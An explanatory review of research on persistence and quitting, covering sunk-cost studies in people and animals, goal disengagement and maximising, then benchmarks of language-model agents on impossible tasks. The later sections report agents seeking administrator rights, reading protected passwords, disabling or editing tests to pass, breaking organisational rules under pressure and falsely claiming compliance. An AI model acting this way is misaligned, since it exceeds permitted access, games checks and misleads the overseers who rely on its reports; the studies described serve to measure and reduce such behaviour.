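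In one survey question, a person has bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin. Both trips turn out to be on the same weekend, and she can't return either ticket. She expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, yet slightly over half of respondents chose Michigan.

In one experiment, respondents decided whether an airline should spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar can't detect, even though a competitor had brought out a better one. When the airline had already spent 90 per cent of a $10 million budget on the plane, 85 per cent of respondents voted to spend the rest. When the airline had not started the project and an employee suggested it, only 17 per cent agreed.

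Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money. When people came to buy season tickets for a university theatre, the seller gave some of them a discount at random. Everyone had come to buy at full price, so the groups should have been equally keen on theatre. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had received a discount. There was no significant difference over the second half.

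Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro used a similar design in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010) but got a different result. They sold water purifier door to door in Zambia and gave surprise discounts to households that had agreed to buy. They found no consistent evidence that paying more made a household use the product more. A household with dirty water has a practical reason to use purifier whatever it paid, so the price may influence its use less.

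If the questions about imaginary choices all measured the same tendency, people who chose the Michigan trip should also tend to finish the plane. Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, put such questions to 395 people in two experiments and found only weak agreement between the answers. They measured agreement with omega, which is close to 1 when a set of questions measures one thing consistently. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Seven questions from Arkes and Blumer's paper scored 0.57, and more varied sets scored between 0.13 and 0.34.

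Sunk costs may still affect some of the answers. A person might choose Michigan because she hates waste and finish the plane because she thinks a manager should complete projects. One of Białek and Biesiada's questions also doesn't seem to test for a sunk cost effect. In their Acme Airlines version, an employee suggests spending the last million on a plane that the firm has spent nothing on yet. Someone who says yes isn't honouring a sunk cost, so including this question would lower the agreement in the first experiment even if the other questions worked perfectly.

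Barry Staw studied a related mistake, *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a project because it is going badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students decided how much research money to give a division of an imaginary company. Some had chosen the division in an earlier round, while others learned that somebody else had chosen it. Staw then told each student whether the division had done well or badly and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave between about $8 million and $10 million.

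Staw attributed the extra $3 million or more to people trying to justify their own decisions. But a student who has chosen a division has also thought of reasons for choosing it, and she may reasonably weigh these against a few bad years, as Morton and Paul's committed student does with one bad exam. Either self-justification or this weighing of reasons could explain the extra money.

### Mice, rats and people in a queue

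Brian Sweis and colleagues tested three species on much the same task in *Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans* (2018). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mice and men struggle to abandon their best laid plans*, they used 32 mice and 10 rats. The hungry animals ran around a maze with four "restaurants", each serving a different flavour of food. At each restaurant, the pitch of a tone signalled how long the animal would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes the human version, in which participants had half an hour to collect short videos from four categories and a download bar showed the wait for each video.

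The countdown started only when the animal or person accepted the offer and entered a waiting area. They could still leave, but would then lose the reward. Suppose a mouse has 10 seconds left to wait. It may have accepted a 15-second offer and waited 5 seconds, or accepted a 25-second offer and waited 15. Its future is the same in both cases, so the time it has already waited should make no difference. But mice, rats and humans were all more likely to stay the longer they had already waited.

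*Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* reports the same pattern in a newer experiment on mice. Only time spent in the waiting area had this effect, not time spent considering an offer beforehand. The pattern was also absent while no offer required a wait longer than 15 seconds.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argued that an animal that ignores the past would produce the same results. Their example is an economist who queues for coffee on her way to work. Some mornings she wants it badly and joins even a long queue, and on others she joins only a short one. If she is far along in a long queue, it is probably a morning when she wants coffee badly. She is more likely to stay for that reason, not because of the time she has already queued.

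Suppose a mouse is keen on half of its visits. It accepts a 15-second wait on every visit but a 25-second wait only when it is keen. It gives up only in the last 10 seconds, 10 per cent of the time when keen and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. It will therefore finish 75 per cent of the short waits and 90 per cent of the long ones. Having waited longer appears to make the mouse more persistent, but it ignores the time it has waited and finishes more of the long waits only because it is keen on all of them.

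In Ott and colleagues' computer model, an animal accepts an offer if its current willingness to wait exceeds the delay. Its willingness then drifts randomly, and the animal leaves if its willingness falls below the time remaining. A million simulated trials produced a pattern like that of the real animals.

The laboratory behind the original experiments replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022). The researchers made the simulated animals accept every offer, so that animals starting long waits were no longer keener than those starting short ones. The effect of time already waited was at least as strong as before. They concluded that it came from two other features of the model. The animal becomes harder to discourage as the remaining time shrinks, and its willingness to wait can drift upwards without limit. When they removed both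 features, the effect disappeared.

This reply doesn't answer the objection to the original interpretation. Even if a simulated animal accepts every offer, it leaves as soon as the time it is willing to wait falls below the time remaining. The reluctant animals therefore leave early, and those that remain are more willing to wait. Redish and colleagues call such an animal sensitive to sunk costs because the time it has waited predicts what it will do. That description fits its behaviour, but the animal makes no mistake by economists' standards, because at each moment it considers only its present willingness and the time left.

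Other results make it more plausible that past waiting has a real effect. Redish and colleagues report that the effect vanished when people had to watch a button for colour changes while they waited, and was weaker in rodents that could predict the delays. People and animals can only respond to time spent waiting if they keep track of it. But distraction could also change how much a person's willingness to wait drifts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

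A cleaner test would shut the exit for a random period after an animal accepts, then open it when every animal has 10 seconds left to wait. Reluctant animals couldn't leave while the exit was shut, so any remaining effect of the time spent would be due to the time itself.

If there is a real effect, it is mostly confined to bad bargains, where the remaining wait is longer than the subject would usually accept for that reward. Redish and colleagues estimated this limit for each subject and each reward. Suppose a mouse's limit for banana pellets is 18 seconds, and it mistakenly accepts a wait of 28. After 5 seconds it still has 23 to go, so it should leave. In cases like this, time already spent seemed to keep animals waiting. After 15 seconds it has only 13 to go, which it would accept even if it had just arrived, so it should stay however long it has already waited. In these cases the effect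 largely disappeared. The one exception was a group of people tested in person, where the difference between good and bad bargains wasn't statistically significant.

Other animals also seem to keep going for too long. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* describes mice that could get food by pressing either of two levers, one of which required more and more presses. They often went back to that lever even after the other had become the better choice. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* points out that comparing species helps to separate possible causes. For instance, people may continue because they have publicly committed to a project, but monkeys following a target on a screen have made no such commitment.

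### Effort already spent

Evidence that people stick with choices because of past mental effort has been harder to reproduce. In a 2009 experiment, Marcus Cunha and Fabio Caldieraro found that people who had worked harder to choose a product were more likely to keep it when a slightly better one appeared. A series of direct replications in 2010 did not find this effect.

Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, suspected that the kind of decision mattered, because someone choosing between two products has a product whether they keep the worse one or switch, while someone who abandons a half-finished project gets nothing for the work already done. They gave 36 students, and then 89 people online, a series of imaginary projects that could each earn them a dollar. To advance a project, a participant had to solve a mental arithmetic problem. Some projects then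 needed a second problem, and the participant could solve it or abandon the project. The chance of success was 40, 50 or 60 per cent and didn't depend on whether the answers were right.

When the chance of success was 50 per cent, a typical student agreed to solve a problem about 75 per cent of the time with no earlier work, and 93 per cent of the time after solving one for the same project. Online, the figure rose from 62 to 93 per cent. A harder first problem made people more willing to continue only when the second was also hard.

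The doubt about the coffee queue applies here too. Bogdanov and colleagues compared all decisions on new projects with decisions on projects that the participant had already accepted once. A participant who was tired or bored when first offered a project would have turned it down and never reached the second decision. Anyone who reached it after a hard problem had also been willing to do hard arithmetic a few seconds earlier. The statistical analysis allows for differences between people, but not for changes in one person's mood from one project to the next. The increase is large, and some of it may well come from past effort, but we can't tell how much from this design. The researchers also note that effort and time spent are hard to separate in this task.

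Someone who continues because of past effort may still gain something by it. In the experiment in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, people worked on their own solution and then sometimes preferred it to an alternative with a better chance of winning money. The paper suggests that this protected their feeling of competence, which is also worth something to them. If so, whether they were irrational depends on whether one counts only the money. But if an observer may always add a feeling that explains the choice, this defence becomes as empty as the claim that every satisficer is optimising.

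### How a fish decides that swimming is useless

In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), Yu Mu and colleagues traced the decision to give up through particular cells in young zebrafish. These fish instinctively swim to hold their position in a current. The researchers held a fish in place and showed it moving stripes, which made it try to swim. Normally, the stripes responded to its attempts by moving as if the fish were going forward. When the researchers switched off this response, the fish first swam harder and then stopped trying for a while.

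The work found a chain of events behind this:

1. Each swim that has no visible effect excites a group of neurons in the hindbrain that release noradrenaline.
2. These neurons act on radial astroglia, cells that are not themselves neurons. With repeated failures, calcium builds up inside them.
3. When the astroglia have become active enough, they excite other neurons that suppress swimming.

When the researchers disabled the astroglia, the fish kept swimming uselessly. When they activated the cells artificially, the fish stopped swimming even though nothing was wrong. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the cells cause the fish to stop.

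*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, by some of the same researchers, traces the signalling chain further. In this experiment the fish's tail was free, and a camera tracked each attempt to swim. The paper found that noradrenaline neurons drive both the early burst of effort and the later passivity, and that the astroglia act through purines, a family of signalling chemicals.

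In effect, the fish stops after enough failures, like the woman with the damaged disk, but unlike her it later tries again, which is sensible for an animal in changing currents. The experiment concerns an innate response that lasts for seconds, so it doesn't show that a person who gives up on a career relies on the same cells.

### Letting go of goals that are out of reach

People who stop working towards a goal may go on wanting it for years, so psychologists define *disengagement* as withdrawing both effort and attachment. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Carsten Wrosch and colleagues introduced a questionnaire in which people report how easily they can disengage when they have to give up an important goal, and how readily they find new goals. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* describes the two as independent tendencies, so someone who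 disengages easily may still struggle to find new goals.

Wrosch and colleagues gave the questionnaire to students, to younger and older adults, and to parents of children with and without cancer. People who scored higher on these tendencies generally reported greater well-being. According to *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, the proposed reason is that letting go spares a person further failures and frees time and energy for other goals.

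The ability to let go of goals is only weakly correlated with well-being, and may not cause it. In 2020 Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath combined results from 7,241 people and found that well-being had a correlation of 0.08 with letting go of goals and 0.19 with taking up new ones. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.08 means that 52.5 per cent of the people who are better than average at letting go also have above-average well-being, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. For taking up new goals the figure is 56 per cent.

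Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) reviewed 235 studies in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* and analyzed distress separately from well-being. The table gives the average correlations across studies.

| | Disengaging | Taking up new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Distress overall | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Stress | −0.25 | −0.32 |
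| Anxiety | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Depression | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Progress towards goals | −0.13 | 0.10 (not significant) |

People who easily let go of unachievable goals report somewhat less distress but no greater happiness or sense of purpose. Those who find new goals report both less distress and more well-being. This fits the idea that quitting ends something painful, while a new goal gives a person something to enjoy. Riddell and colleagues count a reduced version of the old goal as a new goal, which is what Simon's satisficer pursues when it lowers its aspiration level.

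Some results, however, link giving up to worse well-being. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (2024) found that people who disengaged more easily reported less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. Riddell and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.16 between disengaging and impairment, which includes poor physical health, burnout and social difficulties. Giving up might cause impairment by leaving people without a sense of purpose, but illness also forces people to give things up.

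Most of the studies measured everything at the same time, so they can't show whether letting go of a goal makes people feel better, feeling well makes it easier to let go, or an optimistic temperament makes both more likely. About 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments. When Riddell and colleagues used only these, disengaging still had a correlation of −0.12 with distress, and taking up new goals still had a correlation of 0.29 with well-being. This makes it less likely that the results come only from measuring everything at once. But following people over time doesn't rule out a common cause, and the results varied widely between studies. There were also signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. Riddell and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as low to moderate.

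Another limitation of the questionnaire is that it measures how easily people let go of unattainable goals, not whether they can recognise them. Someone who abandons every difficult project may score as highly as someone who gives up only on hopeless ones. Experiments that control whether a goal is attainable come closer to showing when to quit. According to Riddell and colleagues, people in such experiments often got further towards a larger aim once they had given up an impossible step towards it.

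Why people give up a goal is also uncertain, but it seems to depend more on evidence about the goal than on mood. In seven studies, disengagement had a correlation of 0.36 with an *action crisis*, in which setbacks pile up and a person is torn between continuing and giving up. In three studies, it had a correlation of 0.45 with being told that the goal was unsuitable. Negative emotions had no clear relationship with disengagement. People also found it harder to give up goals they had chosen because they cared about them than goals they had pursued under pressure.

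### Are people who want the best less happy?

In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), Barry Schwartz and colleagues tried to measure how far people satisfice. Their questionnaire has 13 statements, on matters such as checking other radio stations while listening to a good one. People with high scores, whom they called maximisers, tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

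In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed 548 students who were looking for their first jobs. Students in the upper half of a scale measuring the tendency to maximise found jobs with starting salaries 20 per cent higher than those in the lower half, about $44,500 compared with $37,100. Yet they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse during the search. The researchers didn't assign students to maximise or satisfice, so the study can't show that satisficing would have made any of them happier or lowered their pay.

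Later researchers disputed what the questionnaire measures, because its statements cover high standards, looking at many alternatives and difficulty in deciding. Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse argued in *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?* (2008) that maximising means only wanting the best. When they measured this with a new scale, it had little relationship with unhappiness. In a 2016 review, Nathan Cheek and Schwartz proposed defining maximising as the goal of choosing the best combined with the habit of searching through alternatives. They treated difficulty in deciding as a possible consequence of maximising.

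None of these scales identifies maximisers in the economists' sense. McCall's worker maximises by accepting the first job that pays above his reservation wage, but he would score lower on the 2002 scale than a student who keeps reading job advertisements after the search has stopped being worth her time.

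## Tests of language-model agents on impossible tasks

An *impossible task* is one that no permitted action completes. Researchers build such tasks to test AI agents because they then know in advance that the agent should stop at some point. By contrast, a person who gives up on a career rarely finds out whether she would have succeeded. Most of the tests use *language-model agents*, in which a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, chooses an action, such as running a command, and reads the result before choosing the next.

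Suppose the task is to pay an invoice. Researchers can make it impossible in several ways, which test different abilities.

| Obstacle | What the agent should do | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no payment tool | Say at the outset that it can't pay | Whether it recognises an infeasible goal |
| The payment tool rejects every attempt | Look into the cause, then stop and report it | How long it continues once the cause is clear |
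| An automatic check demands a different amount from the one on the invoice | Report the contradiction | Whether it takes a shortcut, such as entering a false amount |
| The only way to pay would break a rule | Leave the invoice unpaid and explain why | Whether it breaks the rule |

When a task is impossible, the agent should *hand back* the task, which means stopping, reporting what blocks it and returning it to a person. Continuing after the available evidence shows that it can't succeed by permitted means is *over-persistence*. An agent can also stop too early, but a test made up only of impossible tasks can't detect that, because an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

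### Recognising that a tool is missing

Taking away a tool makes a task impossible only if no other tool can do the same job. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeasiGen, an automatic procedure for finding the tools a task can't be done without.

1. Three strong models attempt a solvable task that comes with a fixed set of tools.
2. The procedure lists the tools that each model used when it succeeded.
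3. It removes every tool that appears on all the lists.

Suppose all three models booked a trip with a flight search and a payment tool, and one of them also used a calendar. The procedure removes the flight search and the payment tool but leaves the calendar. This can fail to make a task infeasible if all three models used the same one of two interchangeable payment tools, since the other would still work. Human checkers reviewed 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94 per cent were infeasible.

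Cheng and colleagues obtained 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 original ones. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to give a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued in 23.5 per cent of cases on average, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did so in 73.9 per cent. The few tasks that were still solvable can account for only about six percentage points of either figure. The models did worst on simulated customer service for shops and airlines, where four of the nine continued more than 90 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is harder to notice when a task has a long chain of dependent steps.

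In one comparison, dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that carries out the plan reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent. But this rate falls whenever a model becomes more inclined to stop, even if it is no better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task that the agent should carry out and a version with one change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

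Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. If these two abilities were unrelated, models would get about 48 per cent of pairs right on average. The actual average was 45.7 per cent, so knowing how to do a task evidently doesn't help a model recognise when to decline it.

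Some of these changes make the task ambiguous or dangerous rather than infeasible. The models coped best when a tool was missing and worst when two sources of information contradicted each other. Some noticed the problem too late. For instance, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. In 74 per cent of the failures where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already read the evidence of it.

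An agent may misread evidence it has already seen. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze an agent's work at a point where the evidence was already on the screen and asked various models for the next action. In one kind of test the goal was unachievable, for example because the user wanted to fill in a field that the form didn't have. Another model judged whether the response reported the problem, kept looking or relied on something invented, such as a button that wasn't there. The models invented something in about 35 to 65 per cent of these cases. These models are all now old, and the judge agreed with human reviewers only about three quarters of the time. The test also covers only a single step, so it can't show how long an agent would have kept looking.

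### Continuing after the evidence is in

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on impossible tasks, using a set of tests called ImpasseBench. They took 102 solvable program-repair tasks and interfered with the agent's working environment in twelve ways. Each agent had 80 steps.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a program whose files only an administrator could change. By the fifth step, its edit had failed, it had seen who owned the files, and it had been denied access. This was enough evidence that the repair needed a person with higher privileges. Instead of stopping, the model kept trying to write to the files, tried to obtain administrator rights, and disabled the test that its repair was supposed to pass. The run ended only when it ran out of steps.

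For each obstacle, Chen and colleagues decided beforehand which observations and recovery attempts would be sufficient evidence. A program then found the step in each run at which the agent had collected that evidence. Six of the twelve obstacles require outside help. Three others only prevent the agent from testing its repair, so it should save its work and report that the repair is untested. Two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed attempts, and in the last case the bug is already gone. An agent therefore fails on the temporary faults if it hands the task back at the first error, and on the six obstacles that require outside help if it never hands the task back.

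On those six, the eight models collected sufficient evidence in 98.6 per cent of runs but used up their budget in 33.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with an added tool that let the model hand the task back, which ended the run and sent a person a structured report. The table compares runs with and without this tool, including only those that reached sufficient evidence.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
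|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence sufficed | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average number of further actions | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that the agent ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents found the obstacle just as quickly with and without the tool, so the tool changed how they responded to it. Agents without the tool could still stop by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The tool gave agents an explicit way to report failure, but Chen and colleagues introduced it together with an instruction to use it, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

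An agent that carries on for 39 more actions isn't necessarily irrational. As with the damaged disk, trying again can be right when the agent has almost nothing to lose, and it loses very little by running another command unless its designers count the time and computing power. But some agents also made unsafe requests, such as trying to read protected passwords or weakening the tests, and they made all of these requests after they had sufficient evidence. About five sixths of their actions came after that point, so the timing alone is weaker evidence than it seems that over-persistence leads to unsafe requests. Better evidence is that the agents made fewer of them when they could hand the task back.

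Most of the improvement came from the models that had persisted longest. The tool reduced the share of runs that used up the budget by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5.6 models had never used up their budget, but they also stopped sooner with the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only about a fifth of the runs where it should have.

The tool also made agents stop too early in ten runs, where they handed back a task because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks that agents could still complete fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent. By comparison, hundreds of runs no longer used up their budget, but temporary faults may be far more common than lasting ones in real work.

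Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a monitor that checked the results of its actions for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused request for access. When the monitor detected one, it sent the agent a reminder to consider what it could still do. The rate at which the agent handed the task back rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent. After a hand-back, a script removed the obstacle and let the agent continue, so the share of repairs completed also rose, from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. On tasks without an obstacle, the model did about as well as before.

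A person who takes over the task also needs to know what the agent has already done. The agents' reports nearly always named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7 per cent gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the reports without being told which model had written each one. Its own reports scored highest, which may be because they were better or because its ratings favoured its own way of writing.

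### Knowing that a search is useless

ImpasseBench establishes what an agent has seen, but not whether the agent has drawn the right conclusion from it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured agents' conclusions separately. They gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After each search, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model whether the latest result was useful. The agent never saw this question, so the question couldn't influence its search.

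When the search tool had failed, the models called its results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Most kept searching until they had used all eight actions. They could often have answered from memory. Left to itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions, but when the researchers made it answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of them.

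It is harder to tell what made the agents stop when they did. An agent that always answers on its last action will have seen more useless results by then than at the start, so it may seem to be responding to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step:

Δ is the chance that the agent answers when every result so far was useless, minus the chance that it answers when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful.

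Δ is zero for an agent that stops based only on elapsed time and positive for one that stops because it has accumulated useless results. It can also be negative for a good reason, since an agent may sensibly answer once it has found something useful. The table gives Δ for four open models under three conditions. In the last two conditions, the rule was to answer after five useless results in a row.

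| Model | No rule | Rule stated in the instructions | Rule enforced by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

Stating the rule made two of the models follow it to a small extent. The software enforced the rule by leaving the agent no action except answering, so the positive values in the last column are expected. But enforcement also led every model to give more correct answers when the search tool had failed.

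Telling the smaller models their budget, and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, got them to answer, but often only on the last action. When the budget doubled from eight actions to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth and did no better. They were responding to the deadline rather than the search results. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small models, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 decided when to stop partly from the evidence, without any help.

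Theories of commitment usually take for granted that an agent will act on its belief that a goal is unachievable. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded robot, for example, drops a delivery once it stops believing that it can succeed. A language-model agent can correctly conclude from its evidence that a task is impossible, then choose its next action as if it hadn't.

### Passing a test that no honest solution passes

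An agent that cannot complete a task may still be able to make it look complete. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens, using programming tasks whose automatic tests were altered to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the answer for a certain input is 2, while the test requires 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut, such as changing the tests or tailoring its program to them.

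This measure is unusually clear because nobody has to judge what the agent intended. But it misses shortcuts that an agent tried without success, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that reported the contradiction from one that simply failed.

In 2025 GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76 per cent of the tests when the task involved a large program with many files and one expected result was wrong. It passed only 2.9 per cent on short, self-contained tasks with the same kind of error. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study.

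The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal on the short tasks. With two contradictory tests and loose instructions, GPT-5 took a shortcut in up to 92 per cent of cases. When the researchers told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, the rate fell to 1 per cent. The rate was still above 85 per cent when they removed the loosest instructions' demand that the model pass every test, so the shortcuts can't be blamed entirely on that demand. On large programs the stricter wording helped less, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

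Allowing agents to submit several solutions, so that they could try again after a failure, raised honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, averaged over all the models, but it also raised the rate of shortcuts on impossible tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. This resembles the earlier example of a maximiser that tries honestly while it has attempts to spare and then falls back on the shortcut.

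To reduce shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task and flag it for a person. GPT-5's shortcut rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1 benefited much less. In ImpasseBench, Qwen3-Coder-30B largely ignored the tool for handing a task back. Together, these results suggest that the option to hand back a task helps only if the model is already disposed to use it. Developers who need more certainty can restrict what the agent can do. Hiding the tests reduced shortcuts almost to zero, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved their performance but ruled out only some shortcuts.

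### Impossible tasks in system cards

Developers also test their models on impossible tasks and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic (2025) included impossible coding tasks in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and later corrected the figures. The table gives the share of impossible coding tasks on which each of three Anthropic models from 2026 tried a shortcut. The table's figures come from two secondary accounts, *Reward Hacking* and an article by the technology site All Things How.

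| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Under ordinary instructions, Opus 4.7 took shortcuts as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but it responded much more when told not to. It did best of the three models when given that instruction, so a test would have shown progress since Opus 4.6 only if it included the instruction. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the tests may have been small. With 40 tasks, for example, the difference between 45 and 37.5 per cent would be three tasks.

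An instruction against shortcuts does not always work. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent with such an instruction. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent, though without the number of tasks it is hard to know whether this was more than chance.

Anthropic has since released stronger models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has extended its testing to longer tasks, more impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, and that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to overstep the limits it is given. This is the developer's assessment of its own product, although outside evaluators also tested the model before its release.

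### What happens when an agent is told to finish

Companies often want agents to work for hours without supervision, so they instruct them to continue until the task is done. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how this instruction affects whether agents follow rules. They simulated seven organisations, including a retailer, a university and a health system, with staff lists, internal documents and messages. In each of 97 scenarios, an agent received an ordinary assignment that it could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, it had to release a batch of payments, but one lacked a required second signature and nobody who could sign was available. The agent could follow the rule only by leaving that payment out and reporting it.

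The researchers made versions of each scenario that differed in only one respect. In one version, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task referred to. In another, the user stated it in the assignment. Every agent did both versions with and without pressure to finish. If an agent broke the rule only under pressure, the task's difficulty and the model's general carelessness can't explain this, because both were the same in the two runs. A further version without the rule showed whether the agent would do the task at all when allowed to.

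The pressure came in three forms. The agent's standing instructions told it to keep working, the assignment ended with an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, and the software sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped. The table gives the average share of tasks on which twelve open models broke the rule.

| Where the rule was | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
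|---|---|---|
| In the user's assignment | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the rule was in a document, pressure to finish raised the violation rate by 11.4 percentage points. The rule's location had a larger effect. Even without pressure, the models broke rules in documents 27.5 percentage points more often than rules in the assignment. The models had usually read the rules they broke. In 98.3 per cent of the violations under pressure, the rule had been displayed before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87.

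The models differed sharply, which the averages don't show. Without pressure, six of them broke between 50 and 66 per cent of the rules in documents, and the other six broke at most 6.2 per cent. With pressure, the rate was 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3. An instruction to finish made most of the models somewhat more likely to break rules, but it evidently doesn't force a capable agent to do so.

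Half of the agents that broke a rule only under pressure did so before the software had sent them back to work even once, so being sent back was not the main cause. In a separate test, the software interrupted agents that had stopped but didn't tell them to continue, and this had almost no effect. The instruction to finish therefore seems to matter more than the extra turns. The researchers had labelled the automatic messages so that agents wouldn't mistake them for permission, and the agents rarely made that mistake.

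A person who relied on the agents' reports would have missed many violations. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only under pressure, the agent falsely claimed to have followed the rule in 60 cases and disclosed the violation in 67. In nearly all the rest, it described its actions without mentioning that they broke the rules. Lee and colleagues drew at most ten cases from each model for each location of the rule, so these numbers don't measure how common false reports are overall. They do illustrate why the researchers checked the final state of the simulated systems instead of trusting the reports.

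The study does not cover the leading commercial models, or models made persistent by training rather than by instructions. OpenAI partly blamed such training for a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems, so the study may understate the effect of persistence.

### Stopping at enough

Most of these tests concern goals that the agent can't reach, but an agent may also fail to stop when its goal has already been met. In one such case in ImpasseBench, the agent is asked to fix a bug that no longer exists. The agent should check the program and report this. The tool for handing back the task made almost no difference here, presumably because nothing was blocking the agent.

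In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues used simple text simulations to test whether language models can keep a quantity near a target. In one kind of simulation, the model had to do this over many rounds and was penalized for both too much and too little. In others, it had to manage several quantities at once.

The models often began well, so they seem to have understood the task. In some runs they kept to the target until the end. In others they later started pushing a quantity ever higher, as if more were always better, or managed one quantity and neglected the rest. They seldom recovered once this started. The failures were more common when the models had several goals to balance.

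Such a model behaves like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but it may be repeating itself rather than pursuing a goal. A language model chooses each action partly from the text of its previous actions, so a few similar ones in a row may lead it to keep repeating them. The difference matters to designers because a better definition of the target would help with a faulty goal but not with repetition. The tests were also very simple and used models that are now old, so they don't show how often current agents overshoot in ordinary work.

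### How test scores carry over to real work

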